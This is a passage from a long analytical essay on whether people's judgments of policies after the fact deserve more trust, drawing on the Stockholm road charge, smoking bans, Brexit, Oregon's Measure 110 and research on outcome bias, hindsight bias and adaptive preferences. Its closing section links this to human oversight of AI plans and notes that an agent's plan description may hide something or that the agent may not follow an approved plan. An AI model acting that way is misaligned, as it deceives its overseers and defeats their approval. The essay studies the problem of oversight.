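The Stockholm surveys and the two-wave Gothenburg survey questioned new people each time, so a change in the results could come from a change in who was asked. In Stockholm this accounts for little of the rise in support. Moving from a county sample to a city sample adds about 3 points, while support rose 31 points between 2005 and 2007. People moving in or out could affect the results over several years, but not over the few months in which support first jumped.

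A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, largely removes this doubt and can link each person's change of mind to what happened to them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion* used mostly panel data on Gothenburg's car owners. Its results suggest that, while opinion as a whole was improving, the charges owners paid made them less favourable to the scheme, even after allowing for their beliefs about what it achieved.

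Another series of surveys in Gothenburg found that acceptance rose most among people who felt the environment had improved or the charge was fairer than they had expected, and fell among those who felt the reverse. This is compatible with the finding that unexpected benefits explained none of the overall change, because pleasant surprises and disappointments can cancel out. It is also uncertain whether these perceptions changed people's acceptance or the other way round. In their review of the Stockholm research, Börjesson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who like the charge become more inclined to believe that it works.

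Even a good panel survey can't separate the effect of loyalty to the new arrangement from that of more favorable newspaper coverage or greater trust in the authorities, since all of these reach everyone at about the same time. Researchers would need a comparison group exposed to one influence but not the others. Stockholm's bypass comes closest to providing one. In 2016, support for the bypass charge rose while support for the charging system as a whole fell, so a general change in trust or media tone is unlikely to explain both. But journeys on the bypass also became much faster, by 40 to 50 percent on the stretches that improved most, and its drivers may simply have liked the result.

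To measure how opinion changed, researchers need to ask people beforehand, because people's later accounts of whether they changed their minds can be unreliable. In 2006, 29 percent of respondents in Stockholm were yes voters who said they had become more positive that year. When a 2007 survey repeated the question, only 13 percent of voters remembered becoming more positive during 2006, although the share planning to vote yes had risen by 19 points.

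### A trial followed by a vote

Stockholm tried the charge for seven months, switched it off and then held a referendum. Among people with an opinion, support rose from 34 percent before the trial to 53 percent during it, then to 65 percent more than a year after the referendum, so the trial closed only part of the gap between support before and after. If the referendum had required 55 percent approval, the charge would have ended despite the support it later gained. Politicians also had to start the trial against the majority's wishes. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise them to do this on the grounds that voters will be glad later, and leaves the question open.

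A trial can help voters judge a road charge only if the effects appear before they vote. Stockholm's traffic fell in the first month, and drivers could see the difference for themselves. A charge meant to persuade people to live closer to work would look like an expense with no benefit after seven months. A short trial can also make a charge look better than it is if drivers overreact at first, as they did in January 2006, or if the worst effects take years to appear.

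The measure must also be reversible. Officials could switch off Stockholm's charge overnight, and most of the traffic came back when they did, though some drivers kept their new habits. But setting up the system and running it for the first year cost about 200 million euros, which took more than three years to earn back, so a no vote would have wasted most of the money.

A vote lets people who regret a plan reverse it only if the authorities are able and willing to undo it, which depends on politics as well as equipment. Stockholm's parties promised in advance to follow the referendum result, and did. Gothenburg's voters had also experienced the charge before their referendum, but the city had already committed the revenue for years ahead, so the charge stayed in place after they voted no.

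Switching the charge off before the referendum may have made Stockholm's vote fairer. If the charge had still been running, a yes vote would have meant keeping things as they were, and people's attachment to the status quo would have favoured yes more strongly. The weeks without the charge also reminded people what traffic had been like before it. Organizers still have to decide who gets a vote, and in Stockholm that decision could have changed the outcome, since the suburbs that voted were mostly against the charge.

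*Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* recommends a trial followed by a referendum where the system is cheap enough to set up, and advises against holding the vote just before the charge begins. It also warns against starting with a simple scheme and revising it later, because support fell after the revisions in both Swedish cities. Stockholm's voters approved the charge in 2006 after trying a peak price of 2 euros. Ten years later the peak price was 3.50 euros, which no one had tried before it became permanent.

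## Smoking bans, Brexit and drug decriminalization: support that rose and support that fell

As with road charges, support for bans on smoking in bars and restaurants grew among smokers in several countries once they had lived with the bans. Support for Brexit fell after Britain voted to leave the European Union (EU). Oregon's voters decriminalized drug possession in 2020, and the state's legislature reversed the decision in 2024. It is much harder to establish how often opinion moves in each direction, because policies that lose support tend to end before anyone runs a late poll.

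### Smoke-free bars and restaurants

In March 2004, Ireland introduced the first comprehensive national ban on smoking in workplaces, including pubs. Cancer Research UK's *Smoking ban gets strong backing from Irish smokers* (2006) reports smokers' support before and after the ban. France extended its ban to bars and restaurants in January 2008. Fong, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, surveyed about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers before the French law took effect. They contacted the same people again in 2008 and 2012, adding new respondents to replace those who dropped out.

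| Support for a total ban | Before | First survey after | About five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish smokers, bars and pubs | 13% | 46% | – |
| Irish smokers, restaurants | 45% | 77% | – |
| French smokers, bars | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| French smokers, restaurants | 53% | 77% | 88% |
| French non-smokers, bars | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| French non-smokers, restaurants | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Smokers opposed the bans in bars beforehand and endorsed them afterward, but the same is not necessarily true of the whole population. If a third of French adults smoked, the figures for bars imply overall support of about 51 percent before the law and 75 percent in the first survey afterward. The French government, unlike Stockholm's politicians, was probably not defying a large majority.

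The French study had no comparison country, so some of the rise might have happened without a ban. Two other studies had comparison groups. Fong's *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* describes research on 769 smokers in Ireland and 416 in the United Kingdom, where no such law yet applied. *The impact of smokefree legislation in Scotland* (Hyland, Hassan and colleagues, 2009) compared Scotland with the rest of the UK, which introduced its bans later, and found that support rose more in Scotland. A general change in attitudes to smoking would have affected both places, so it can't explain the difference.

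Quitting probably explains little of the rise in support among French smokers. By 2012, about 17 percent of the people the study counted as smokers had quit, which could have raised support without changing any smoker's mind. But Fong and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of former and current smokers.

Smokers knew beforehand that a ban would send them outside. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people who know they will lose have no reason to change sides, yet smokers' support for smoke-free bars more than doubled in France and more than tripled in Ireland. Smokers may have misjudged how the ban would affect them. Almost half of Irish smokers said the law had made them more likely to quit. In France, the share of smokers with smoke-free homes rose from 23 to 37 percent, although opponents had warned that people would smoke more at home. In Scotland, people went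 to pubs and restaurants about as often as people elsewhere in the UK. Smokers may also have persuaded themselves to like a rule they could not avoid, in which case their later approval is weaker evidence of the ban's merits.

### Brexit: a country that changed its mind more than its voters did

In June 2016, 52 percent of voters chose to leave the EU. The polling company YouGov has since asked regularly whether, in hindsight, Britain was right or wrong to do so. About five weeks after the vote, 46 percent said right and 42 percent wrong. By November 2022, the figures were 32 and 56 percent. According to YouGov's *In their own words* (2026), they were 30 and 57 percent around the tenth anniversary, so most of the shift had happened by late 2022.

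Most Leave voters don't regret their vote. In June 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Nine years after the EU referendum, where does public opinion stand* that 68 percent of them still thought the decision was right. YouGov's *Britons back closer relationship with Europe as UK and EU reset relations* describes another survey, in which 18 percent of Leave voters said they had made the wrong decision.

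Much of the rest of the shift comes from changes in the electorate's makeup. Older people voted heavily for Leave, and many have since died. People who were too young to vote in 2016 have replaced them, and most oppose Brexit. Frese, Härkönen and Hix, in *Will support for Brexit become extinct?*, calculated how YouGov's results would have changed if each generation had kept its 2016 views and only the mix of generations had shifted. This replacement of voters accounted for about 35 percent of the fall in support by 2022.

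Kellner (2026), in *Britain's pro-Brexit majority has literally died out*, did a similar calculation in millions of voters. He is a former president of YouGov who argues for closer ties with the EU. The table follows his estimates step by step, with running totals and percentages calculated from them and the 2016 result.

| | Remain or rejoin | Leave or stay out | Remain or rejoin share |
|---|---|---|---|
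| Votes in 2016 | 16.1m | 17.4m | 48% |
| Without those who have died | 14.0m | 13.6m | 51% |
| With new voters | 17.5m | 14.3m | 55% |
| With changed minds | 20.0m | 11.8m | 63% |

On these figures, deaths and new voters account for about 7 of the 15 points, and changed minds for the other 8. Kellner attributes a larger share to voter replacement than Frese and colleagues do, partly because he covers four more years and partly because he looks at how people would vote now rather than whether the decision was right. He also has to guess how many young people would turn out, and he leaves out people who could have voted in 2016 but didn't. That omission could matter, since Curtice (2025), in *Five Years On*, found that people who did not vote in 2016, including those then too young, preferred rejoining to staying out by 54 to 24 percent.

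People who were too young to vote in 2016 never approved Brexit, so only Leave voters who changed their minds count as having approved it and then regretted it. Kellner estimates that five million people have switched sides, three quarters of them from Leave, which is a little over a quarter of the Leave voters still alive. The other quarter of the switchers voted Remain but now prefer the outcome, with Britain outside the EU.

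The timing suggests many Leave voters changed their minds after seeing Brexit's effects. Britain left in January 2020, and the transition period, during which little changed in practice, ended that December. In mid-2021, 82 percent of voters on both sides would still have voted the same way, according to What UK Thinks' *Five Years On* (2021). Among Conservative supporters, Frese and colleagues found that nearly every generation grew more favourable to Brexit until 2020 and less favourable afterward.

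Curtice looked at which disappointments were linked to Leave voters changing their minds. Of the Leave voters who thought Brexit had given Britain more control over its own affairs, 78 percent would vote to stay out, compared with 34 percent of those who thought it had not. Beliefs about the economy were also strongly linked to how people would vote. Beliefs about immigration had little connection, even though many Leave voters had expected immigration to fall and it instead reached a record in the year to March 2023. Of those who blamed Brexit for higher immigration, 61 percent would vote to stay out, compared with 68 percent of the rest. These comparisons can't show what caused what, because someone who has turned against Brexit for another reason may then blame it for high prices.

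Voters also had to guess what "leave" would mean. The ballot did not specify a trade deal or an immigration policy, and politicians spent years deciding both. One Leave voter, who still backs the plan she thought she was voting for, told YouGov that the promised control over laws and borders had not arrived and that the country would be better off if it had "come out fully". Another said he would not have voted Leave had he known that the result would bring in a new prime minister through an internal party contest, a consequence the ballot paper did not mention.

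"Rejoin" is just as vague. Full Fact's *Brexit* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which likely voters favoured rejoining by 63 to 34 percent. A month later, YouGov asked about rejoining without Britain's old exemptions, which would mean adopting the euro and joining the Schengen passport-free area, and found 40 percent in support and 41 percent opposed. A plan to reverse Brexit could therefore lose much of its support once the terms became clear, as Brexit did.

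Brexit lost support even though it had become the status quo. The loss-aversion model described earlier can explain this only if people compared the result with what they had hoped for, and many Leave voters had high hopes. *A change of heart* (Kellner, 2026) cites research by the National Centre for Social Research in which 57 percent of Leave voters in 2017 expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. By 2024, most Leave voters felt that those hopes had been dashed.

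### Measure 110 and the arrival of fentanyl

In November 2020, about 58 percent of Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, making Oregon the first American state to decriminalize personal possession of all illegal drugs. The measure also moved millions of dollars into treatment and other services. It took effect in February 2021. Fatal overdoses rose by about 50 percent that year, treatment services did not grow fast enough, and police officials complained that they could no longer deal with public drug use. In March 2024 the legislature voted to make possession a crime again, starting in September.

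Legislators took that decision without a second referendum. The repeal shows that the measure had lost the political support it needed to survive, but not how many of the people who voted yes had changed their minds.

Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, discuss two earlier studies that disagreed about whether the measure caused the extra deaths. Spencer attributed 182 additional deaths in 2021 to the measure, an increase of 23 percent, while Joshi and colleagues detected no effect. Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid that had spread across the United States from east to west over several years. Fentanyl's sharpest jump in Oregon came in the first half of 2021, just as the measure took effect.

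Zoorob and colleagues used trends in Oregon and other states to estimate how many people would have died without the measure. Without adjusting for fentanyl, they found that Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected. When they adjusted for the share of drug samples sent to police laboratories that contained fentanyl, they found 0.51 fewer deaths than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The plausible range over 2021 and 2022 runs from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so even its upper end is below Spencer's figure for 2021 alone.

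A possible weakness of the adjustment is that police may have sent different samples to the laboratories once possession was no longer a crime, which could have changed the fentanyl share. Fentanyl and the law also arrived in the same six months, so no analysis of one state can cleanly separate their effects. But fentanyl was clearly on its way before the measure took effect. According to *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*, deaths involving illicit fentanyl in the western United States rose 94 percent between July 2019 and December 2020.

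People who judge a policy afterward know what happened, but not what caused it. An Oregonian who voted yes and then saw overdoses rise by half didn't know what would have happened without the measure. The obvious inference, that the measure caused the rise, was probably wrong. She might still have had good reasons for regret that don't depend on the dispute over deaths, such as the slow growth of treatment.

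Brexit's economic effects are also hard to isolate, because the pandemic and the war in Ukraine hit Britain's economy soon after it left. Full Fact cites one research team's estimate that Brexit had made the economy 6 to 8 percent smaller by the end of 2025, and an objection from the economist Patrick Minford that some of the countries the team used for comparison are nothing like Britain. Most published estimates find a loss, so Leave voters who blame Brexit for economic damage have better evidence than Oregonians who blame Measure 110 for overdoses. But Leave voters can't tell how much of the increase in their own bills Brexit caused.

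### Why the surviving cases mislead

Suppose governments adopt 100 policies that most people oppose. Support then rises for 50 and falls for 50, and governments repeal 40 of the 50 that lost support. A researcher who later polls people about the 60 surviving policies will find that support rose for 50 of them, or 83 percent, although it rose for only half of the original 100.

Fong and colleagues could ask French smokers about a ban that had been in force for almost five years. Oregon's Measure 110 lasted three and a half years, so no one can know whether Oregonians would have come to support it by the fifth. Plans that voters or politicians reject at the start, such as Edinburgh's road charge, are never judged on their results.

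The sample is further skewed because people who write about changes of opinion naturally choose cases where opinion changed. Stockholm's road charge and Brexit make better stories than Bergen's road charge, where average opinion barely moved.

How a policy came into force also affects which way opinion can move. Brexit and Measure 110 both needed a majority on voting day. Because opinion fluctuates, a plan may win a referendum when its support is unusually high, and that support will then tend to fall even if nobody learns anything new. Stockholm's politicians started their trial when support was unusually low, which left more room for it to rise. The timing of the first measurement may therefore explain some of the difference between the cases where support rose and those where it fell.

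Gathering studies systematically is better than starting from famous examples. In *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues (2013) found 200 studies of attitudes to policies on tobacco, alcohol, diet and exercise. More than half came from North America, and tobacco was the most common subject. They summarized the findings in words, so their review gives no rate at which support rises or falls. A second review, *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, concludes that people accept intrusive policies less readily but accept them more with time. The studies it covers used methods and answer scales too different to combine statistically.

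Support for health policies therefore seems to rise after they take effect, but how often this happens is unknown. Both reviews also depend on which policies researchers had chosen to study, and neither covers trade or criminal justice, the areas of the two regretted decisions. Measuring the rate would require listing every policy a government adopted in a given period and asking the same question about each one before it began and at fixed dates afterward, even if the government had since repealed it.

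### What might explain the difference

The smoking bans had quick, obvious results. In France, the share of people who saw others smoking on their last visit to a bar fell from about 95 percent to 4 percent in the first survey after the ban. Stockholm's drivers also noticed the change within weeks. The main benefit that Leave voters cite, sovereignty, is hard to see from day to day, and the economic costs built up slowly. Oregon's new treatment services took time to expand, while drug use on the street was visible at once.

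People also knew what a smoking ban would involve, because "no smoking in bars" describes nearly the whole policy. "Leave the EU" left most of the important choices to politicians whom voters might not trust to make them. Measure 110 was in between, since the legal change was clear but its success depended on how well officials ran the treatment programme. An overseer who approves an AI agent's one-line plan is more like the Leave voter than the French smoker, because the agent still has important choices to make.

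Luck also played a part. Each of the regretted policies coincided with a disaster that it did not cause, or at least not alone. No comparable disaster hit Stockholm in 2006. The financial crisis reached France soon after its smoking ban, but nobody had a reason to blame the ban for it.

All three explanations are plausible, but there are far too few cases to test them. Support rose for smoking bans and Stockholm's charge, and fell for Brexit and Measure 110. If a coin toss decided whether each of these four cases had some irrelevant feature, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that both rising cases had it and both falling cases lacked it, or the reverse. Among ten unrelated features like this, there would be about a 74 percent chance that at least one fit the pattern perfectly. The method of adoption also fits perfectly, since both falling cases began with a referendum and neither rising case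 did.

The road charges in Bergen and Gothenburg, where opinion did not follow results, already count against the simplest version of the first explanation.

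## Whether the later judgment deserves more trust

One reason to trust a person's later judgment of a plan more is that she has experienced the result, while her earlier judgment rested on a description and a forecast. Similarly, when two people disagree about a restaurant and only one has eaten there, most listeners believe the one who has. A Leave voter in 2026 knows things about Brexit that nobody could have known in 2016, including what form leaving took. A Stockholm driver knows what the congestion charge costs her each month and how long her journey takes.

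The earlier judge may also ignore drawbacks that she could have thought of herself. In *Side effects may include*, people rated a policy, listed its good and bad consequences, and rated it again. Their second ratings were reliably lower. In their first ratings, they had apparently counted the benefit of solving the problem but left out the side effects, which they considered only when asked. Someone who judges the policy after it has taken effect needs no prompting, because the side effects have already happened.

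But besides learning facts, she has had good or bad luck and has had to live with the result, and the plan may have changed what she cares about. Any of these could change her judgment even if she has learned nothing about whether the plan was good.

### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students used a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

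The students had all the relevant information that the physician had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of his thinking from the patient's death. They rated seven matched pairs of cases, one version ending in success and the other in failure, spaced well apart in a list of 15. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, but the average rating was still 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no also showed the bias.

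In another experiment, 40 students used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man's decision between $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. He would find out what the gamble paid whichever he chose.

| | The gamble wins | The gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| He takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The second row matters for refused plans. The man who played safe received less credit if the gamble he turned down would have won, even though he could not have known that.

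Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, each of whom read about only one outcome. The gap in ratings was larger than in the original study. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, and rated the same decision made by the patient 1.76 and 0.90. However, the bias may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance outcomes influence how ethical a decision seems.

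Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that outcomes should count. Even the 44 who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success. The majority's view is mistaken in the bypass case but reasonable in many others. As Baron and Hershey point out, a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead.

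How much one result should count depends on how sure the judge is of the odds. If she is certain that the risk of death is 8 percent, a death should not change her estimate. If she thinks 8 and 16 percent are equally likely, a death should raise her probability for the higher figure from one half to two thirds, because a death is twice as likely at that risk. A successful operation would hardly change her mind, because its probability is 92 percent under one figure and 84 percent under the other. She would learn far more from 100 operations, since she could expect about 8 deaths at the lower risk and 16 at the higher.

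### Surprises that no longer seem surprising

To judge her earlier decision fairly, a person has to remember how uncertain things looked at the time. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome affects people's sense of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a short account of an event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one, though for most of these students that outcome was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

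Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in each one students gave an outcome a higher chance if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and estimates for unlikely outcomes rose the most in relative terms.

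The students also read the evidence differently. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought that the British had won considered this highly relevant, while those who thought that the Gurkhas had won considered it much less relevant.

Some adjustment would be reasonable, since the result of a war can teach a reader something about the two armies. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*,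 detected no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. The size of the bias in this task is therefore uncertain.

When hindsight bias occurs, it makes regret harsher than it should be. A homeowner whose extension darkened the kitchen may feel that she should have seen it coming, even though the drawings gave her little reason to expect it. The bias also affects people who are pleased with a result. If a risky plan's success seems almost certain in retrospect, they may approve the next one too easily. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people underestimate how much they still have to learn.

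### Approval that arrives within days

If people come to like a policy because of its benefits, their support should grow as the benefits appear. A jump in the first few days would need another explanation. The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) looked for such jumps by surveying people just before and just after three changes took effect. She suspected that people rationalize a new reality, finding reasons to think well of it because they are stuck with it.

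The first change was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably, but the samples were so small that the two groups could easily have differed from the start.

Her second study concerned an Ontario law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. All 248 smokers in the study first estimated how much of their smoking they did in these places. About half answered again two days before the law took effect, and the rest two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that those who answered before the law repeated their earlier estimates, while those who answered after it gave lower ones. Laurin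 interprets this to mean that they had adjusted their memories so that the law seemed to restrict them less. This is indirect evidence at best, since the estimates were about smoking habits, not opinions of the law.

The third study is the most convincing. Laurin surveyed the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* reports that the shift occurred whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. It also occurred among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

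A president can't have delivered many benefits within three days, so Laurin's explanation is plausible. But experience can still change people's views in the short gap between surveys. A shopper can discover within a week that she hardly misses bottled water, and an opponent of Trump who feared riots on inauguration day would have been relieved by the evening. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that news coverage of the inauguration influenced everyone that week.

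Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, ran experiments with a total of 4,629 people in Britain and Germany, asking their views on measures such as a speed limit, a vaccine mandate and a tax on meat. According to TUM's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), half of them read that the measure was about to begin, and half that it had been in place for a year. The second group objected less, although they had not lived with the measure either. They might have reasoned that a rule that had lasted a year could not be too bad. Still, the result shows that approval can be higher after a policy starts even if nobody has learned from its effects.

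Granulo and colleagues blame the earlier judgment for the difference. Before a rule takes effect, people focus on what they will personally lose, and afterward they pay more attention to what society gains. In one experiment, people who read about the social benefits in advance were less opposed. However, this change in attention doesn't show which view is more accurate, because people who stop thinking about a freedom they lost are still without it.

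Opposition beforehand may also be exaggerated because people resist a restriction more when it might still be stopped. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Students who read that the limits would definitely come into force were more favourable than a control group, who read only that experts thought lower limits would improve safety. Students who read that the limits were likely but still needed a vote were less favourable than the control group, though this difference was only borderline significant. In a follow-up, 258 Americans read about a possible ban on using a phone while driving. They attached less importance to using their phones if the ban was certain, and more if it might still fail. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

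Polls may overstate people's lasting objections to a plan while it can still be stopped, and their approval once it is in force. The difference between a poll taken before and one taken after includes both errors, along with anything people have learned.

### Wanting what one can have

The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called preferences like the fox's adaptive. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, and he doesn't realize why. Elster argued that satisfying such a preference is a poor measure of how well things turned out for someone.

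For example, an employer might replace private offices with one large room. A year later, workers who can't easily find another job report that they like the room. Some may have discovered that they enjoy company, which is ordinary learning. Others may have adapted to something they could not change. Elster's account suggests that offering the offices back would help tell the two groups apart. Workers who learned something about themselves should still prefer the large room, while those who merely adapted should lose their enthusiasm for it. Gilbert and Ebert's students, who came to like a photograph more only if they could not exchange it, resembled the workers who adapted.

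If the workers are used to the large room, status quo bias may keep them there even when they are offered their old offices back. A fairer test would ask them to choose when neither arrangement is the current one, perhaps during a move to another building.

Critics reply that outsiders can use the idea to dismiss anyone who is content with a life the outsiders would not choose. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who rejects the view that a deaf person's preference for her own life is a case of sour grapes. A deaf person knows a great deal about being deaf that her hearing critics don't. Adapting can also be a gain, since a worker who has stopped missing her office is happier than one who still resents losing it. But her contentment is then evidence that she copes well, and little evidence about whether the employer should have removed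 the offices.

### Glad of the wrong choice

A person can judge her past with full information and no self-deception and still be a poor guide to what she should have done. Harman considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows that if she does, she will love him and be glad he exists. But her future love and gladness are no reason to conceive now, when waiting would be much better for her.

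Harman examines a principle that seems to support the girl's reasoning. Under this principle, people who expect to have a reasonable preference in the future should adopt it now, provided they also expect to be at least as well informed and as good a judge by then. The corresponding principle for beliefs is attractive because beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom one loves. As a mother, the girl will reasonably prefer the world that contains her son, even while she recognizes that waiting would have been better. At fourteen, she doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer it.

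If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that instead. Since she will endorse whichever choice she makes, she can't use that endorsement to decide between them. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad of it, but if she doesn't, she will be glad in a milder way, as people are when they have been prudent.

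Harman applies the same argument to hearing parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They and their child may later be glad of the choice, because deafness will have shaped the person they love. Harman believes they should still choose the implant, but acknowledges that this is controversial. Readers who think a deaf life is no worse than a hearing one will reject this example, but the case of the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on it.

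The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that these cases all involve love, so the principle might hold everywhere else. Harman answers that once a general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a restricted version of it. Pettit's point still has some practical force, because plans such as setting a speed limit rarely involve love. Harman also accepts that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually good reasoning. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to a film may correctly expect to be glad she worked, and she will be glad because working is the better choice.

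The argument is even weaker when one person chooses for another. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that when a choice may change who another person becomes, the prospect of that person's later gladness can justify it only within limits. A parent or government that relies on this future gladness may be helping to produce it.

### Plans that change the judge

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have already become vampires say they love their new lives and would never go back. She can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Even if her friends are sincere, their enthusiasm may be just another effect of being a vampire.

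Paul argues that some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, lead to experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. The person doesn't know what she is choosing beforehand, and she has different values afterward, so it is unclear why either judgment should be decisive. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences will be like.

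The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat their future values as uncertain, like other facts about the future. If 70 percent of similar people rate life as a parent at 8 out of 10 and the rest rate it at 3, a prospective parent can expect a rating of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. This calculation accounts for her ignorance of what parenthood is like, but it doesn't settle whether she should count the ratings of people whose values parenthood has changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to a person's past, present and future values, but the person still has to decide how much to give each.

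Most of the plans in the earlier sections change people much less than this. A road charge may change a driver's route without changing her values. Joining an army is closer to Paul's cases. In one of Harman's examples, someone who likes challenging authority knows that military service would make her respect it, and that she would then be pleased with the change. Her later approval would show only that serving in the army tends to make soldiers approve of it.

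### When later endorsement is good evidence

These problems all matter because endorsement is informative only to the extent that people are more likely to endorse a good plan than a bad one. The table shows what follows if half of all plans are good and everyone either endorses or regrets the result.

| Good plans that people endorse | Bad plans that people endorse | Chance that an endorsed plan is good | Chance that a regretted plan is bad |
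|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 67% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The fourteen-year-old fits the last row, because she will be glad whatever she does. The third row describes people who rationalize nearly everything that happens to them. Their approval is almost worthless as evidence, but their regret is more informative because they have such a strong tendency to approve. For this reason, the fall in support for Brexit after Britain left deserves more attention than an equal rise would have, although voters may also have blamed Brexit for some bad luck.

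Nobody knows these percentages for real plans. But three conditions make it more likely that a person's endorsement depends on how good the plan was.

A person's later judgment deserves more trust if she knows the alternatives, ideally from recent experience, and could still choose one of them. A worker who has had both kinds of office in the past year and can still have either has less need to talk herself into liking the one she has.

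The plan should also not have changed her in a way she would have rejected beforehand. A smoker who wanted to quit and did so after a smoking ban can reasonably trust her new opinion of the ban, but the recruit who valued her independence can't assume the same about her opinion of the army. This condition is easiest to check by asking people about the change in advance, since their memories of their earlier values may change too. The condition is cautious, because education sometimes improves people in ways they would have refused. If it isn't met, the later endorsement might still be right, but it needs other evidence to support it.

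Finally, she should separate the quality of the decision from luck. For a single decision, she can write down the odds as they appeared at the time and judge the choice by them. For a decision that comes up often, she can look at many results together, so that good and bad luck largely cancel out.

Stockholm's referendum of September 2006 meets these conditions unusually well. Voters had recently experienced the city both with and without the road charge, and they could still choose either. The charge was off when they voted, so they had no need to reconcile themselves to it. The yes vote was only slightly lower than the spring poll would suggest for the city, whereas support should have collapsed over the summer if it had depended only on the charge being in force. Paying the charge is unlikely to have changed anyone's deeper values, and luck can't easily explain why traffic fell when the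 charge began and rose again when it stopped.

Voters were therefore well placed to judge the charge by its results, but it is less clear that they did, since support had risen much more than belief in its benefits. The referendums at least had different results, with Stockholm voting for the charge and Gothenburg against it, whereas support in the polls rose in both cities. Two fairly close votes are weak evidence, especially as Gothenburg's charge was still running when people voted. Still, the 53 percent yes vote in Stockholm in 2006 is better evidence for the charge than the 68 percent support in 2011, when memories of the old traffic had faded.

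## Experiments in which people judge AI plans before they are carried out

Stockholm's voters had tried the road charge before they voted on it, but someone asked to approve an AI system's plan usually has only a description to go on. She may misjudge how well the plan will work, or the description may hide something important. Even if she judges the plan correctly, the agent may not follow it. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly since 2025. People in these experiments approve too many bad AI plans, but nobody has tested whether people also reject AI plans whose results they would have welcomed.

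### Research ideas that looked better on paper

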